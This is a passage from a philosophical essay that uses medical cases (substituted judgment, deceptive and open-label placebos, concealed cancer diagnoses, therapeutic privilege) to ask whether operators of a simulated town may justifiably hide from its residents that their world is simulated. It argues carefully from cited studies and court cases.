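The town's operators may be able to read the residents' minds, or at least the programs that produce them. If so, they could predict what the baker would say far more accurately than his wife could. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a modest version for medicine, software that would predict what a particular patient would have chosen. Its opening case is a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.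 A good prediction would be valuable there because nobody can ask her, whereas the baker can answer for himself.

Accurate prediction would remove Bok's worry about uncertainty, but it would not give the operators any standing to speak for the baker. They are much like MacKenzie's stranger who knows everything about you. The baker has never let them act for him in the way he has let his wife accept invitations and order the flour. He also can't be willing to put up with a lie for their sake, because he doesn't know they exist.

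Parents enrol small children in school without asking them, but they lose most of this freedom as their children grow up. The baker is an adult, so the operators could not claim much of it by comparing themselves to his parents. He also had no earlier life outside the town in which anyone could have asked him, so he could not have had a talk like the widower's with his daughter.

A professional carer who lacks standing can ask the family. The operators could likewise ask the baker's wife whether the baker would want to know the truth, and she could probably answer better than they could. But she lives in the town too, so they would have to tell her the truth first, and they would then be asking her to deceive him.

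The residents would probably also disagree with one another. If a perfect prediction showed that 6,000 of them would want the truth and 4,000 would not, the wishes of the 4,000 could not excuse deceiving the other 6,000.

### Asking in general terms

We let friends who plan a surprise party presume the guest's consent, because asking her would give the secret away. Within a few hours she knows everything and can say that she hates surprises. The operators of a simulated world may say that they can't ask without giving the secret away either, but they don't plan to tell the minds inside it later, so those minds would never get the chance to object.

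The operators could ask a vaguer question, much as a doctor can ask a patient, before the test results arrive, how much she wants to know. The librarian might hand out a questionnaire asking, "If there were an upsetting truth about the world that you could do nothing to change, would you want to know it?" If most residents said yes, the operators could no longer presume that residents would prefer not to know. They would learn less from a no, because the florist might be thinking of an asteroid due in a thousand years and not realize that the question concerned her own existence.

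The florist's answer would not authorise the deception either. The volunteers who read the warning in the painkiller experiment knew that the researchers were misleading them about the study, and agreed to it, whereas she would think she was helping the library with a survey. To ask her properly, the operators would have to say something like "We look after this world, and we have kept an important fact about it from you." Many residents would guess the fact at once. Researchers can admit that they are deceiving someone without revealing the details, but the operators would reveal most of their secret just by admitting that they exist.

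The question could still be useful. A resident who heard only this much could decide not to ask any more, and her ignorance of the rest would then be her own choice. The operators might refuse to ask even this because they expect most residents to demand the truth. They would then be like researchers who leave out the warning because it would put volunteers off, and they would already have good reason to think that they lack consent.

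People who choose to enter a simulation have authorised their own deception if they know beforehand when they will come out and that they will forget it is a simulation.

### Preferences that the operators installed

The operators could avoid an unwelcome answer by designing residents who would rather not know, much as the engineers designed a space probe that longed to dive into the sun. Every resident would then sincerely say that she did not want to learn any deep truth about her world, and the operators could confirm her sincerity by checking her mind.

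One reason to take her at her word is that nobody chooses where their preferences come from. If a preference counted only when its owner had created it, no preference would count. A woman who inherited her mother's placid temperament and has never cared what the universe is made of is still entitled to say that she doesn't want to discuss it.

But her mother did not give her that temperament to protect a secret. Asking for consent is supposed to let people stop whoever wants to deceive them. The operators chose the residents' answer before asking, so none of them could say no.

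An installed preference still affects how others should treat the person who has it. The florist really would dislike learning the truth, so a visiting technician who had no part in designing her should not tell her unasked. He could put the notice in the library, where she could leave it unread. But if she asked the librarian whether the world was a simulation, her supposed preference for ignorance would no longer be a reason to lie to her.

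## When the benefit depends on a false belief: deceptive placebos

The care worker lies to the widower because the truth would hurt him. The doctor with the sugar pills deceives his patient because he expects her false belief to help her. If she thinks the pills contain medicine, her back may hurt less. She is also a competent adult who could understand and remember the truth, so she is more like the residents of the simulated town than anyone with advanced dementia is. If her doctor may deceive her, the operators might defend their own deception by arguing that the residents also benefit from a false belief.

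### Pure and impure placebos

A placebo is a treatment that the doctor believes has no direct effect on the patient's condition. It is deceptive if the doctor intends the patient to believe otherwise. Pure placebos, such as sugar pills and injections of salt water, contain nothing that acts on the condition. Impure placebos work for some conditions but not for the one the doctor is treating, as when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, which kills bacteria but not viruses, for a cold. *Placebo Use in the United Kingdom* (Howick, Bishop and colleagues, 2013) uses this distinction but calls it a rough guide, since sugar is not inert for a person with diabetes.

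Researchers explain placebo effects mainly by expectation and conditioning, and *Placebo Studies and Patient Care* mentions both. With expectation, a patient feels less pain because she is confident of relief. With conditioning, pills have brought her relief before, so swallowing one sets off part of the same response. A patient may need a false belief to expect relief, but a conditioned response might occur whatever she believes.

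Groll (2011), in *What You Don't Know Can Help You*, describes an experiment on pain and swelling after wisdom tooth removal. Ultrasound treatment helped just as much with the machine switched off, as long as the patient and the therapist both thought it was on. The therapist was therefore not lying to the patient.

### What doctors prescribe and what they tell patients

Howick and colleagues surveyed British general practitioners (GPs) online in 2012, and 783 of the 1,715 they contacted replied. Of those who replied, 97 per cent had used an impure placebo at least once in their career, and 12 per cent had used a pure one. The figure for impure placebos is so high partly because the survey counted encouraging remarks and unnecessary blood tests as impure placebos.

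Wolters, Peerdeman and colleagues (2025), in *Prescriptions of Essentially Placebo Treatments Among General Practitioners in 21 Countries*, asked GPs how often they prescribed treatments that they thought helped only in some non-biological way. Of the 818 who answered, 84 per cent had done so at least once, but in the UK only 56 per cent had. The typical GP did it about once in 150 consultations. The national samples were probably not representative, but the gap between 97 and 56 per cent suggests that the wording of the question greatly affects the reported rate.

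About 82 per cent of the GPs in the 2012 survey thought placebos unacceptable when they involve deception. Yet only 9 per cent of those who had prescribed pure placebos and 8 per cent of those who had prescribed impure ones told patients that the treatment was a placebo. About half told them it had helped many other patients. American doctors were no more open in a 2008 survey reported in American Medical News (2012). Five per cent called the treatment a placebo, while 68 per cent called it a medicine not typically used for the patient's condition but which might help.

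Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, suggests that many of these doctors think they deceive nobody as long as what they say is true. But a patient who hears that a pill has helped others will naturally suppose that something in the pill helped them. Pugh thinks doctors most likely leave out the rest because they want the patient to suppose this, in which case some GPs are deceiving themselves as well as their patients.

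The American Medical Association (AMA) requires more openness. Under its *Use of Placebo in Clinical Practice* (2022), doctors may use placebos only if they enlist the patient's cooperation and obtain her general consent to a placebo. They must not give one merely to placate a difficult patient; the AMA prefers that they reassure and encourage the patient instead. Doctors need not say exactly when they will give the placebo. A patient could agree that one of her next few prescriptions will be inert without learning which, much like authorised deception in research.

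Some doctors doubted that this could work. Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical* (2006) reports that when the AMA debated the matter in 2006, a committee heard many examples in which the patient's knowledge "would nullify the placebo effect". The rule also has a gap, because it covers only what the doctor believes is a placebo. A doctor who thinks vitamins cure exhaustion has nothing to disclose. *Clinical Use of Placebos* (2012) considers a stricter policy that would require doctors to follow the profession's consensus about which treatments work.

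### Foddy's case for deceiving patients

In 2009 the philosopher Bennett Foddy argued that doctors can have a duty to deceive, because they ought to help their patients and sometimes a placebo is the only treatment that will help. Foddy thinks a placebo works fully only if the patient believes it is ordinary medicine. Pugh quotes his conclusion that placebos, if doctors use them at all, "ought to be used deceptively".

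In *The Ethical Placebo*, Foddy imagines a patient called John, whose eyes itch from a viral infection that no drug will cure. His doctor, Susan, gives him a bottle of salt water. She tells him that the drops will make his eyes more comfortable but will not clear the redness, and she believes both claims. John correctly believes that the drops will make him feel better, but he also falsely believes that they work the way other eye drops do. Susan has deceived him because she intended him to hold that false belief.

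Foddy argues that placebos are a special case because the belief "I will feel better" comes true when the patient holds it. He compares this to encouraging a man who is rehearsing a speech for his son's wedding badly because he lacks confidence. A friend who is famous for his toasts tells him the speech will be very well received, so the man relaxes and the speech goes well.

Foddy would permit such a deception if the true belief depends on the false one and benefits the patient by the patient's own standards. He argues that Susan is not being paternalistic, because John came to her asking for relief. Similarly, a friend who takes away an addict's drugs at his request is respecting his wishes.

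But the addict asked for exactly what his friend did. John asked for relief, but he was also deceived. Foddy replies that patients need not consent to every step of their treatment, and that a doctor may choose a thermometer without asking. A thermometer works just as well if the patient knows how it works, though, whereas Susan has to hide how the drops work. She serves John's goal but bypasses his choice about how to reach it.

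Foddy sets strict limits. He rules out a deceptive placebo wherever a reasonable patient might choose another treatment, because the doctor would be taking that choice away. The doctor may promise relief only from symptoms, so that the patient comes back if he gets worse, and may never use a placebo to get rid of someone. By these limits, the doctor in the back pain case should not have given the woman sugar pills. He had no diagnosis and pain was her only symptom, so relieving it could have delayed the discovery of its cause, and Foddy advises against placebos in that situation.

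He also holds that if John asks what is in the drops, Susan must admit that they are a placebo, even though they will then stop working. In his view, a second lie would only hide the first. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, since the second lie might keep John comfortable just as the first did. The limit makes more sense if John's question shows that he wants to know.

Foddy thinks depression is the clearest case for deceptive placebos, but this view depends on a claim by the psychologist Irving Kirsch that antidepressants work entirely through the placebo effect. A psychiatrist who thinks the drugs do more than that has a real alternative to offer, so Foddy's rule would not allow them to deceive the patient.

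### Pugh's three ravines

Pugh reaches a similar conclusion by asking how deception affects autonomy under two theories. According to James Stacey Taylor's theory, if someone secretly shapes your information to get you to make a particular decision, they control that decision and it is not your own. Taylor's example is Iago, who controls Othello in this way.

Suzy Killmister has a theory of autonomy based on whether people can act effectively, on which someone can lack autonomy without being deceived. Suppose a woman who wants cake mistakes the cupboard for the fridge and is about to bite into a roll of dog food. Nobody has tricked her, but Killmister thinks she is not acting autonomously, because her action cannot get her what she wants.

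Pugh tests both theories with a case in which Jim and Becky are running through a jungle from a beast and must jump a ravine to escape. Jim is ahead and describes the ravine to Becky by walkie-talkie. Each of them can jump five metres, but Becky thinks she can manage only four, and she will fail if she believes the ravine is wider than that.

In the first case, the ravine is three metres wide, but Jim dislikes Becky and tells her it is six, so she stays to fight a beast she cannot beat instead of trying to jump. Under both theories, this is a loss of autonomy, because Jim has taken over her decision and kept her from getting what she wants. A doctor who prescribes a placebo to get rid of an annoying patient also puts his own goal in place of the patient's.

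In the second case, Jim means well but misjudges the distance. He says the gap is three metres when it is four and a half, so Becky prepares for a short jump and falls in. Her decision was her own on Taylor's theory, because Jim was not trying to manipulate her, but not on Killmister's, because the wrong figure ruined her attempt. Pugh's medical equivalent is an incompetent doctor who expects a placebo to cure a life-threatening illness when an effective treatment is readily available.

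In the third case, the ravine is five metres wide. Jim knows this but tells Becky it is four, and she puts all her effort into the jump and gets across. Taylor's theory still counts this as a loss of autonomy, because Jim chose his words to make her jump. On Killmister's theory, the false belief helped her, because she could not have saved herself without it.

Pugh concludes that Taylor's theory is incomplete because it does not distinguish a lie that serves Becky's goal from one that replaces her goal with Jim's. Becky has lost her say over the means, which Pugh calls local autonomy, but she keeps her global autonomy, which concerns the goals that matter most to her.

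Pugh derives two conditions for a deceptive placebo. First, the doctor must be acting for the patient's own goal and have good reason to think the patient would rank relief above knowing the truth about the treatment. Second, the doctor must have good reason to think the deception is necessary, because no other treatment would do and this one would fail if the patient knew what it was.

The third ravine case shows that a false belief can help someone act on her own priorities. But the case is persuasive partly because Becky will die if she doesn't jump, and Pugh admits that placebos hardly ever save lives. Jim also has no time to ask Becky how she feels about being lied to. The woman with back pain has had it for years, so her doctor has time to ask what she thinks of placebos before deciding whether to prescribe one.

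### Whether the patient would rather know

Hester and Talisse objected to Foddy's argument, saying that a patient might reasonably value the truth about his condition more than any relief from a placebo. Foddy doubted that a reasonable patient could rank truth above health. But the legal scholar Adam Kolber gives the example of religious believers whose faith forbids them to take inert medicines, and Pugh adds that people with mild symptoms might also prefer to know the truth.

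Pugh's main reply is that the doctor cannot avoid guessing what her patient values. If no other treatment exists and she withholds the placebo, she is assuming that he cares more about the truth than about relief. So she should guess as well as she can, based on what she knows of him and how badly he is suffering. Pugh thinks the doctor could justifiably deceive a man whose irritable bowel syndrome causes him great pain and keeps him from having a social life.

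However, a wrong guess in favour of honesty is easier to correct. If the doctor says, "I have no drug that will help with this," the man can reply that he would like her to try anything, and would rather not hear what is in it. He has then more or less authorised the deception himself. If she deceives him when he would have wanted the truth, he never learns that there was anything to object to.

Pugh agrees with the philosopher Anne Barnhill that a full answer needs more data on what patients think of placebos. But if a survey found that 90 per cent of patients would accept a deceptive placebo, a doctor who gave one to 100 typical patients would still be acting against the wishes of about ten of them, and she could not tell from the survey which ten. Pugh accepts that the question then becomes one of justice, in which we have to weigh the relief that most patients gain against the wrong done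 to the rest.

He also considers having every patient sign a form in advance, but rejects this because, as Kolber warns, patients might start to doubt all their medicines. For the same reason, he ends by suggesting that deceptive placebos should perhaps remain against the rules, even where using one would respect the patient's autonomy. This fits badly with Bok's requirement that a deceiver's reasons be acceptable to a reasonable public, since deceptive placebos would work best if the public thought doctors never used them.

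### Groll's argument that placebos must deceive

If Groll is right, whether placebos require deception follows from what expectation is, so no trial is needed to find out. Groll argues that to expect something is partly to believe that your expecting it is not what will bring it about. For example, if you expect duck soup for dinner, you can explain this by saying that you intend to cook it, but not by saying that you expect it. If so, a patient who gets better because she expects to must be wrong about why she is getting better, and a doctor who gives her a placebo is using her mistake as part of the treatment.

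On this view even a careful explanation is deceptive. Walter Brown, a doctor, proposed telling a depressed patient, "Mrs Jones", that her pills contain no drug but "may trigger or stimulate the body's own healing processes". Groll objects that this suggests a process that would work whatever she expected. He concludes that placebos can never meet the ideal of informed consent, so anyone who defends them has to say that a patient's good can sometimes override autonomy. Pugh would answer that in the third ravine Jim's lie helps Becky's autonomy too.

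Groll's account of expectation is too strict, though. A tennis player can know that she serves better when she expects to serve well, and still expect to, because this expectation has helped her in earlier matches. Similarly, a patient can expect a sugar pill to help because it has helped other people who knew what they were taking. The argument also assumes that placebos work through expectation, but they may work partly through conditioning.

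Groll mentions a 1965 study that seemed to find patients improving on pills they knew to be inert, and argues that the patients cannot really have understood what made the pills placebos. But unless he has some other way of checking what patients understand, he could say the same of any trial that contradicted him.

### Trials of honest placebos

Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, randomly assigned 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome to three weeks of either open-label placebos, which patients know to be placebos, or no treatment. Staff gave both groups equally warm attention. The bottle was labelled "placebo pills". Beforehand, a doctor or nurse told everyone that the pills were inert, that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond automatically like Pavlov's dogs, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that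 it was vital to take the pills faithfully.

At the end of the study, 59 per cent of patients who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of those who didn't. Most patients seem to have understood what they were taking. When the researchers asked patients what they thought was in the pills, 22 of the 29 who answered wrote sugar, flour, calcium or nothing. Only one suggested it might be a test medication.

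The trial was short, and Kaptchuk and colleagues recruited partly through advertisements for "a novel mind-body management study", which may have attracted people who already believed in mind-body treatments. Foddy raised the more important objection that comparing an honest placebo with no treatment does not show that the honest placebo works as well as a deceptive one.

Anthony Lembo, who had worked on the first trial, led a second trial that came closer to this comparison. ACRP's *Open-Label (Honest) Placebos May Work as Well as Double-Blind Placebos* (2021) reports that 69 per cent of the patients on open-label placebo improved, a significantly better result than in the group given no pills. Their symptoms improved about as much as those of patients on double-blind placebo, who did not know whether their pills were active. According to *Genomic Effects Associated With Response to Placebo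 Treatment in a Randomized Trial*, treatment lasted six weeks, and a few patients took peppermint oil so that the trial could include a double-blind group.

Patients given a double-blind placebo, however, know that their pills may be inert, so they have not been lied to. They probably expect less benefit than patients whose doctor simply says the pills are medicine. The trial therefore counts against the idea that placebos work only when patients are unsure what they are taking, but a confident lie might still have worked better than either placebo.

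Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025) pooled 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*. They measured the difference between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Open-label placebos beat the control conditions by 0.35 standard deviations, a small effect. The benefit was larger in patients (0.47) than in healthy volunteers (0.29).

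The effect was 0.39 for outcomes that participants reported themselves, such as pain or mood, but only 0.09 for objective outcomes, such as physiological measurements and task performance, which is small enough to be due to chance. Fendel and colleagues rated only two of the 60 trials as having a low risk of bias. People who know they have had a treatment may report feeling better partly out of politeness.

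None of the control groups received a deceptive placebo. Most received no treatment, a place on a waiting list or their usual care. Some received a "covert placebo", meaning the same pill or spray with a technical explanation meant to avoid raising hopes. So Fendel and colleagues provide good evidence that honest placebos make people say they feel better, but no evidence about how much more a deceptive placebo would help.

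A lie might matter more when people have to perform, as Becky does. Stopper, Wabnegger and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of an open-label placebo on divergent thinking performance*, asked 105 adults to think up unusual uses for objects such as socks and combs. Before a second attempt, two thirds took a capsule they knew was a placebo, labelled as a boost to either creativity or mood. Their mood and attention ratings rose, but they did not produce more ideas or more original ones. In an earlier experiment, people became more inventive after smelling something that researchers falsely described as a creativity enhancer. The comparison is weak evidence that the lie matters, because the two experiments differed in other ways, but it fits the lack of a clear effect on objective outcomes.

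Stopper and colleagues cite direct comparisons suggesting that open-label and deceptive placebos can have similar effects in certain contexts. *Can an Open-Label Placebo Be as Effective as a Deceptive Placebo?* sets out a protocol for a further comparison.

### What a lie would add

Pugh acknowledges that his conclusion depends on deceptive placebos working better than honest ones. The trials have not shown that he is wrong, but a doctor can no longer assume that the only options are a lie and no relief, because an honest placebo is now an option too. Fendel and colleagues' analysis includes trials on chronic low back pain, so the doctor could have offered the woman her sugar pills and told her what they were.

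This also makes Pugh's first condition harder to meet. Suppose an honest placebo would reduce a woman's pain from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and a deceptive one to 4. The lie would account for only one of the three points of relief, and her doctor would need reason to think she would accept being deceived for that one point. He could at least try the honest pill first, and if it worked well enough, he would have no reason to lie.

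Doctors sometimes conclude too quickly that they must deceive a patient about her whole treatment when she only needs to be ignorant of one detail. Rorty and Frankel's *The Paradoxical Placebo* defends a doctor who wants to give an anxious teenager with a heart defect drips of either a heart drug or salt water, without telling her about the salt water. If she improves as much on either, her symptoms are a poor guide to when she needs a heart transplant. The test is for her own good, and it would fail if she knew what was in each drip. But her doctor could tell her that some drips will contain only salt water, without saying which. Rorty and Frankel fear that this would make the test less informative and might damage her trust, but patients in ordinary drug trials accept the same uncertainty.

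### The two conditions in the simulated town

To use Pugh's argument, the operators would have to name a goal that the residents can reach only if they don't know what their world is, and that the residents themselves rank above knowing. The residents would keep most of what they care about after learning the truth, including the baker's trade and friendships, and the parks committee's plans for the bandstand.

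Undistracted striving is a better candidate. Suppose a young cellist practises six hours a day because she wants to be the best player the town has ever had. If she learned that her cello and her hands were simulated, she might lose heart and give up. The operators could say she is like Becky, who can jump the ravine only if she doesn't know how wide it is.

The operators would need evidence that she would give up. Until researchers gave patients placebos openly, many doctors assumed that placebos had to be concealed to work. The equivalent test for the operators would be a town whose residents had always known that they lived in a simulation. If the cellists there practised just as hard, residents would not need to be kept ignorant. Without such evidence, operators are only guessing, and their guess favours keeping the secret.

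Even if the cellist did give up, she might have a good reason. Becky wants to cross and is able to, but she holds back out of fear. The cellist, by contrast, might think carefully about the news and decide she would rather spend her life on something else. The operators would then have been keeping her working toward a goal she would have dropped, which is closer to what Jim does in the first ravine.

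Placebos have three further advantages over the operators' deception. First, John's belief that he will feel better comes true because he holds it, but the residents' belief that their town is not simulated stays false however firmly they hold it. Second, Susan misleads John only about how one bottle of drops works, whereas the residents are wrong about the world in which they choose all their goals. The operators therefore cannot say that they have taken away only some of the residents' choice of means. Third, patients ask a doctor for help, but the residents have not asked the operators for any.

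A short delay could meet both conditions. Suppose the operators have decided to tell everyone at noon, and at eleven the town's surgeon begins a four-hour operation. She wants her patient to live, would surely rank that above hearing the news on time, and might make a fatal mistake if she heard it while operating. The operators should wait until she has finished, but this would justify a delay of only a few hours.

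### Finding things out for oneself

Some people value searching freely for the truth as well as finding it. A religious woman in the town might want to seek God without anyone forcing a conclusion on her. If the operators announced themselves, she might be too frightened of their power to think freely, and might start praying mainly to stay on good terms with them.

But she wants to know, among other things, whether anybody made her world. If the librarian tells her that it is not a simulation, she is no better off than the woman with the dog food, because the false answer leads her away from what she is sincerely looking for. The truth would leave much of her search open, because the operators did not make their own world and she could go on asking who did, if anyone.

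The amateur physicist might likewise want to discover the structure of space for himself, just as someone doing a crossword doesn't want a friend to read out the answers. The operators could cite this wish as a reason for keeping quiet while he works, but it gives them no reason to alter his readings, which is like changing the crossword's clues. It also stops being a reason for silence once he asks for the answer. Foddy thinks Susan should tell John the truth when he asks about his eye drops, and by that standard the librarian should tell the physicist.

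### Ignorance that is useful to the operators

Some of the operators' own goals may require keeping the residents ignorant. A university that secretly studies how the town governs itself would meet Pugh's second condition better than most doctors do, since telling the residents might spoil its results. But it would fail the first, because the results are the university's goal, not the residents'.

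The university might reply that some residents would be glad to help, such as the town's schoolteacher, who loves science and might be proud to contribute to it. But when Foddy explains why a doctor may not use placebos for his own convenience, he quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that wanting the same ends as one's coercers "is not the same as sharing those ends". The schoolteacher is going about her life while other people collect data on it. Her love of science is a reason to invite her to join the study, which she has not yet done.

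The findings might also benefit the residents, if the university used them to help the town settle its disputes. Their case would then be more like that of the teenager with the heart defect, who was tested for her own good. But the residents would still have to value better town meetings more than knowing what their world is, and the university would have to show that it could not help them openly.

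Operators can gain from a deception and still meet the first condition. A doctor whose placebo eases a patient's pain may also be glad to see him less often, but the doctor still meets the condition if the patient's relief would have been reason enough to prescribe it. The university can ask what it would do if the study ended tomorrow and the town kept running. If it would then put up a notice in the library, it has been keeping the secret for the sake of the study.

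## When the truth itself would hurt: concealed diagnoses

The surgeon of 1955 lies because he expects the truth to harm his patient, not because any treatment depends on the patient believing in the ulcer. His patient is a competent adult, as are the residents of the simulated town. If the town's operators said that the truth would devastate the residents, they would be making the surgeon's argument, which doctors have largely given up.

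### How doctors came to tell patients

In 1672 the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth. According to *Talking to patients about cancer*, a BMJ editorial, he feared that it might seriously damage medical practice and concluded that it would not catch on. Doctors did not widely adopt the practice for about three centuries.

Thomas Percival, a Manchester physician whose *Medical Ethics* (1803) became the model for later professional codes, thought a patient could lose his right to the truth. If the father of a large family asked a question and an honest answer might kill him, his right to that answer was "suspended, and even annihilated". Percival thought the doctor should then put aside his dislike of lying, but that such emergencies were rare. He knew that others disagreed. Samuel Johnson hated lies to the sick more than any other kind because he suspected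 he had often been told them himself. The clergyman Thomas Gisborne thought doctors could limit what they told a patient, as long as everything they said was true.

Gisborne's rule is easier to keep than it looks, because a true statement can still mislead. Percival tells of Lady Russell, whose daughter had just died in childbirth while another daughter was recovering from giving birth. When the surviving daughter asked after her sister, Lady Russell, who had seen her in her coffin, replied, "I have seen your sister out of bed to-day."

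The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, adopted in 1847, borrowed some of Percival's wording. Doctors were to warn a patient's friends of real danger, but to warn the patient himself only "if absolutely necessary", and preferably through somebody else. The code's stated reason was that a doctor's words or manner could shorten a sick person's life. An introduction to the Association's *Principles of Medical Ethics* (1957) describes the code as basically unchanged until that year, despite several revisions. The surgeon of 1955 trained in this tradition, although the 1847 code only required doctors to avoid discouraging patients and included no instruction to give a false diagnosis such as an ulcer.

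In 1961 Donald Oken surveyed doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago and found that 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Even those who did tell patients often avoided the word "cancer", CancerNetwork reports. The doctors said they had learned their approach from experience, but their other answers suggested that they had started from feelings and personal convictions.

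Doctors' attitudes then reversed. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack and colleagues, 1979) reports the results of sending the same questionnaire to 699 staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. The two surveys covered different hospitals, and doctors who favoured honesty may have been more likely to answer the second. Neither seems likely to explain a change from 90 per cent against telling to 97 per cent in favour.

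The doctors in the later survey also gave clinical experience as their main reason. Experience could support either telling or concealing, because a doctor who follows one policy rarely sees the results of the other. If he never tells patients they have cancer, he sees how they take the news only when they find out by accident or from a colleague's blunder, and he remembers the bad cases. CancerNetwork repeats one doctor's story of a man who seemed healthy until he learned that he had cancer, then lost interest in life and quickly died. Doctors who always tell can't see which patients would have spent a happier last summer believing they had an ulcer.

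Between the surveys, chemotherapy and radiotherapy gave more patients a reason to hope, and doctors could not easily give a patient months of chemotherapy while telling him he had an ulcer. American courts also began to require informed consent, which means that a patient must know what a treatment involves before agreeing to it. The LSU Law Center's *Paternalism in Medicine* credits this requirement with ending the older kind of medical paternalism.

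Evidence of what patients wanted probably mattered less, because doctors had known some of it for years. Time reported that William Kelly and Stanley Friesen asked 100 cancer patients in 1950 whether they preferred to know their diagnosis, and 89 said yes. But 85 of them already knew, so most were approving of what had already happened. Later surveys asked the general public. George Annas, a health lawyer, cites a 1982 poll in which 96 per cent of Americans wanted to be told if they had cancer.

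In the same poll, 85 per cent wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if their cancer usually killed within a year. Doctors were much less willing to give one. For a patient with advanced lung cancer, 13 per cent would give the plain statistics, and another 28 per cent would say that they couldn't be sure but that most people lived no longer than a year. Nearly two decades later, *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001) reported that doctors who referred patients to hospices in Chicago said they would give a frank estimate only 37 per cent of the time, even to a patient who asked for it. Otherwise they would give no estimate or one they did not believe. It seems that many doctors now told patients they had cancer but still concealed how long they were likely to live.

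### The harm argument

The argument for the old practice is that telling the patient will cause grave distress or even suicide, that the doctor can foresee this, and that preventing it matters more than the patient's claim to the truth. If all of that is true, the doctor should keep the diagnosis to himself.

In *Medical Paternalism* (Buchanan, 1978), the philosopher Allen Buchanan disputes the claim that doctors can foresee the harm. A doctor must judge that telling the patient would do more harm on balance than concealing the diagnosis, not just that the truth would hurt. That means comparing two possible futures for this particular patient. The doctor would need to know how the patient has coped with earlier crises, what he has promised other people, and what he would hate to leave unfinished. Surgical training doesn't teach these things, and although an old friend might know them, a surgeon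 who has just met the patient doesn't.

Buchanan argues that even a reliable prediction of suicide would not be enough to justify concealing a diagnosis. Whether a man facing a slow and painful death would be better off living through it depends partly on what makes a life worth having, and doctors have no special authority on that. The physician in Korsgaard's story, who felt "burned" by a patient's suicide, treated this as a medical question.

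A defender of the surgeon could reply that if the surgeon can't tell which future would be worse, he can't know that honesty is better either. This is true, so Buchanan's point works only together with the general presumption against lying. Under that presumption, the surgeon needs a special reason to deceive, and he doesn't have one if he is guessing about which future would be worse.

Whether preventing harm outweighs the claim to know surely depends on the harm. Hill's exception for preventing a major disaster might cover a likely suicide, but hardly a month of low spirits.

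### How much harm the truth does

Some patients do kill themselves soon after bad news. Fang and colleagues (2012), in *Suicide and Cardiovascular Death after a Cancer Diagnosis*, followed about six million Swedes, more than half a million of whom were diagnosed with cancer for the first time. In the week after diagnosis, these patients were 12.6 times as likely as people without cancer to kill themselves and 5.6 times as likely to die of heart and circulatory disease. Over the first year, they were about three times as likely to kill themselves. The association's doctors of 1847 could have cited these findings in support of their view.

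But there were 29 suicides in the first week and 260 in the first year. Even if silence had prevented every suicide above the ordinary rate, doctors would have had to deceive roughly 3,000 patients for a year to save one life. Silence would probably have saved fewer, since some of these people were in pain or already very ill, and telling them they had an ulcer would not have changed that. Deaths from heart disease were much more common, with 1,318 in the first week. Shock may explain some of them, but cancer itself strains the body, and doctors often discover it while treating someone for another serious illness.

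To separate the effect of the news from the effect of the disease, researchers need to tell some people and not others. In the REVEAL trial, reported in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009), Green, Roberts and colleagues tested 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's for a gene variant that makes the disease more likely. They chose at random which participants would learn their results and then measured everyone's mood for a year.

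Those who learned their results were no more anxious or depressed on average than those who did not. This was true even of people who learned they carried the variant, although carriers were more distressed about the test than non-carriers. People who were very distressed before testing were more likely to have trouble afterwards.

All the participants had volunteered to find out, counsellors prepared them for it, and the researchers had excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. A raised risk of a disease in old age is also much milder news than an inoperable cancer. The trial therefore can't show that the surgeon's patient would have coped, but it does show that doctors can't predict how badly people will take news just from how bad it sounds.

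Huntington's disease is a harder case, because people who carry the gene will almost certainly develop an incurable, fatal brain disease. Almqvist and colleagues (1999) collected reports from testing centres around the world on 4,527 people who had learned their results. Forty-four of them, or about 1 per cent, had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. The five who killed themselves all had symptoms already. But everyone in the study had chosen to be tested, and many others at risk never are, perhaps because they rightly expect to take the news badly.

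### Therapeutic privilege

The law in the United States and Britain makes a narrow exception, called therapeutic privilege, that lets a doctor withhold information when disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health.

*Canterbury v. Spence*, decided by a federal appeals court in Washington in 1972, concerned Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old who became paralysed after an operation on his back. His surgeon had not told him that about one such patient in a hundred suffers paralysis. The surgeon argued that mentioning the risk might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The judges held that doctors must disclose whatever risks a reasonable patient would think important. They allowed doctors to withhold a risk when hearing of it would leave a patient too distraught to decide rationally. But they warned that this exception must not "devour the disclosure rule itself",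 and they did not let doctors withhold a risk merely because the patient might refuse treatment.

The UK Supreme Court reached much the same position in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician knew the baby's shoulders had a 9 to 10 per cent chance of getting stuck during birth. She did not tell Montgomery because she believed that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court allowed doctors to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm a patient's health, but not to stop her making a choice they think unwise.

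In both cases the doctor feared what the patient would decide. Therapeutic privilege is meant for a different fear, that hearing the information will itself injure her. The surgeon of 1955 might have had either fear, or both.

Professional rules are at least as strict. The American College of Physicians' *ACP Ethics Manual* (2012) tells doctors to use the privilege rarely and only after consulting a colleague. Britain's General Medical Council says that serious harm means more than a patient becoming upset or refusing treatment. The American Medical Association, which once told doctors to warn the patient last, now considers it unethical to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient cannot make an informed decision.

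Consulting a colleague is a sensible requirement, because the patient cannot challenge a decision she doesn't know anyone has made. Even where the privilege applies, it lets a doctor withhold a fact, but it has never given him a general licence to tell the patient something false instead, such as that she has an ulcer.

### Families who keep the diagnosis to themselves

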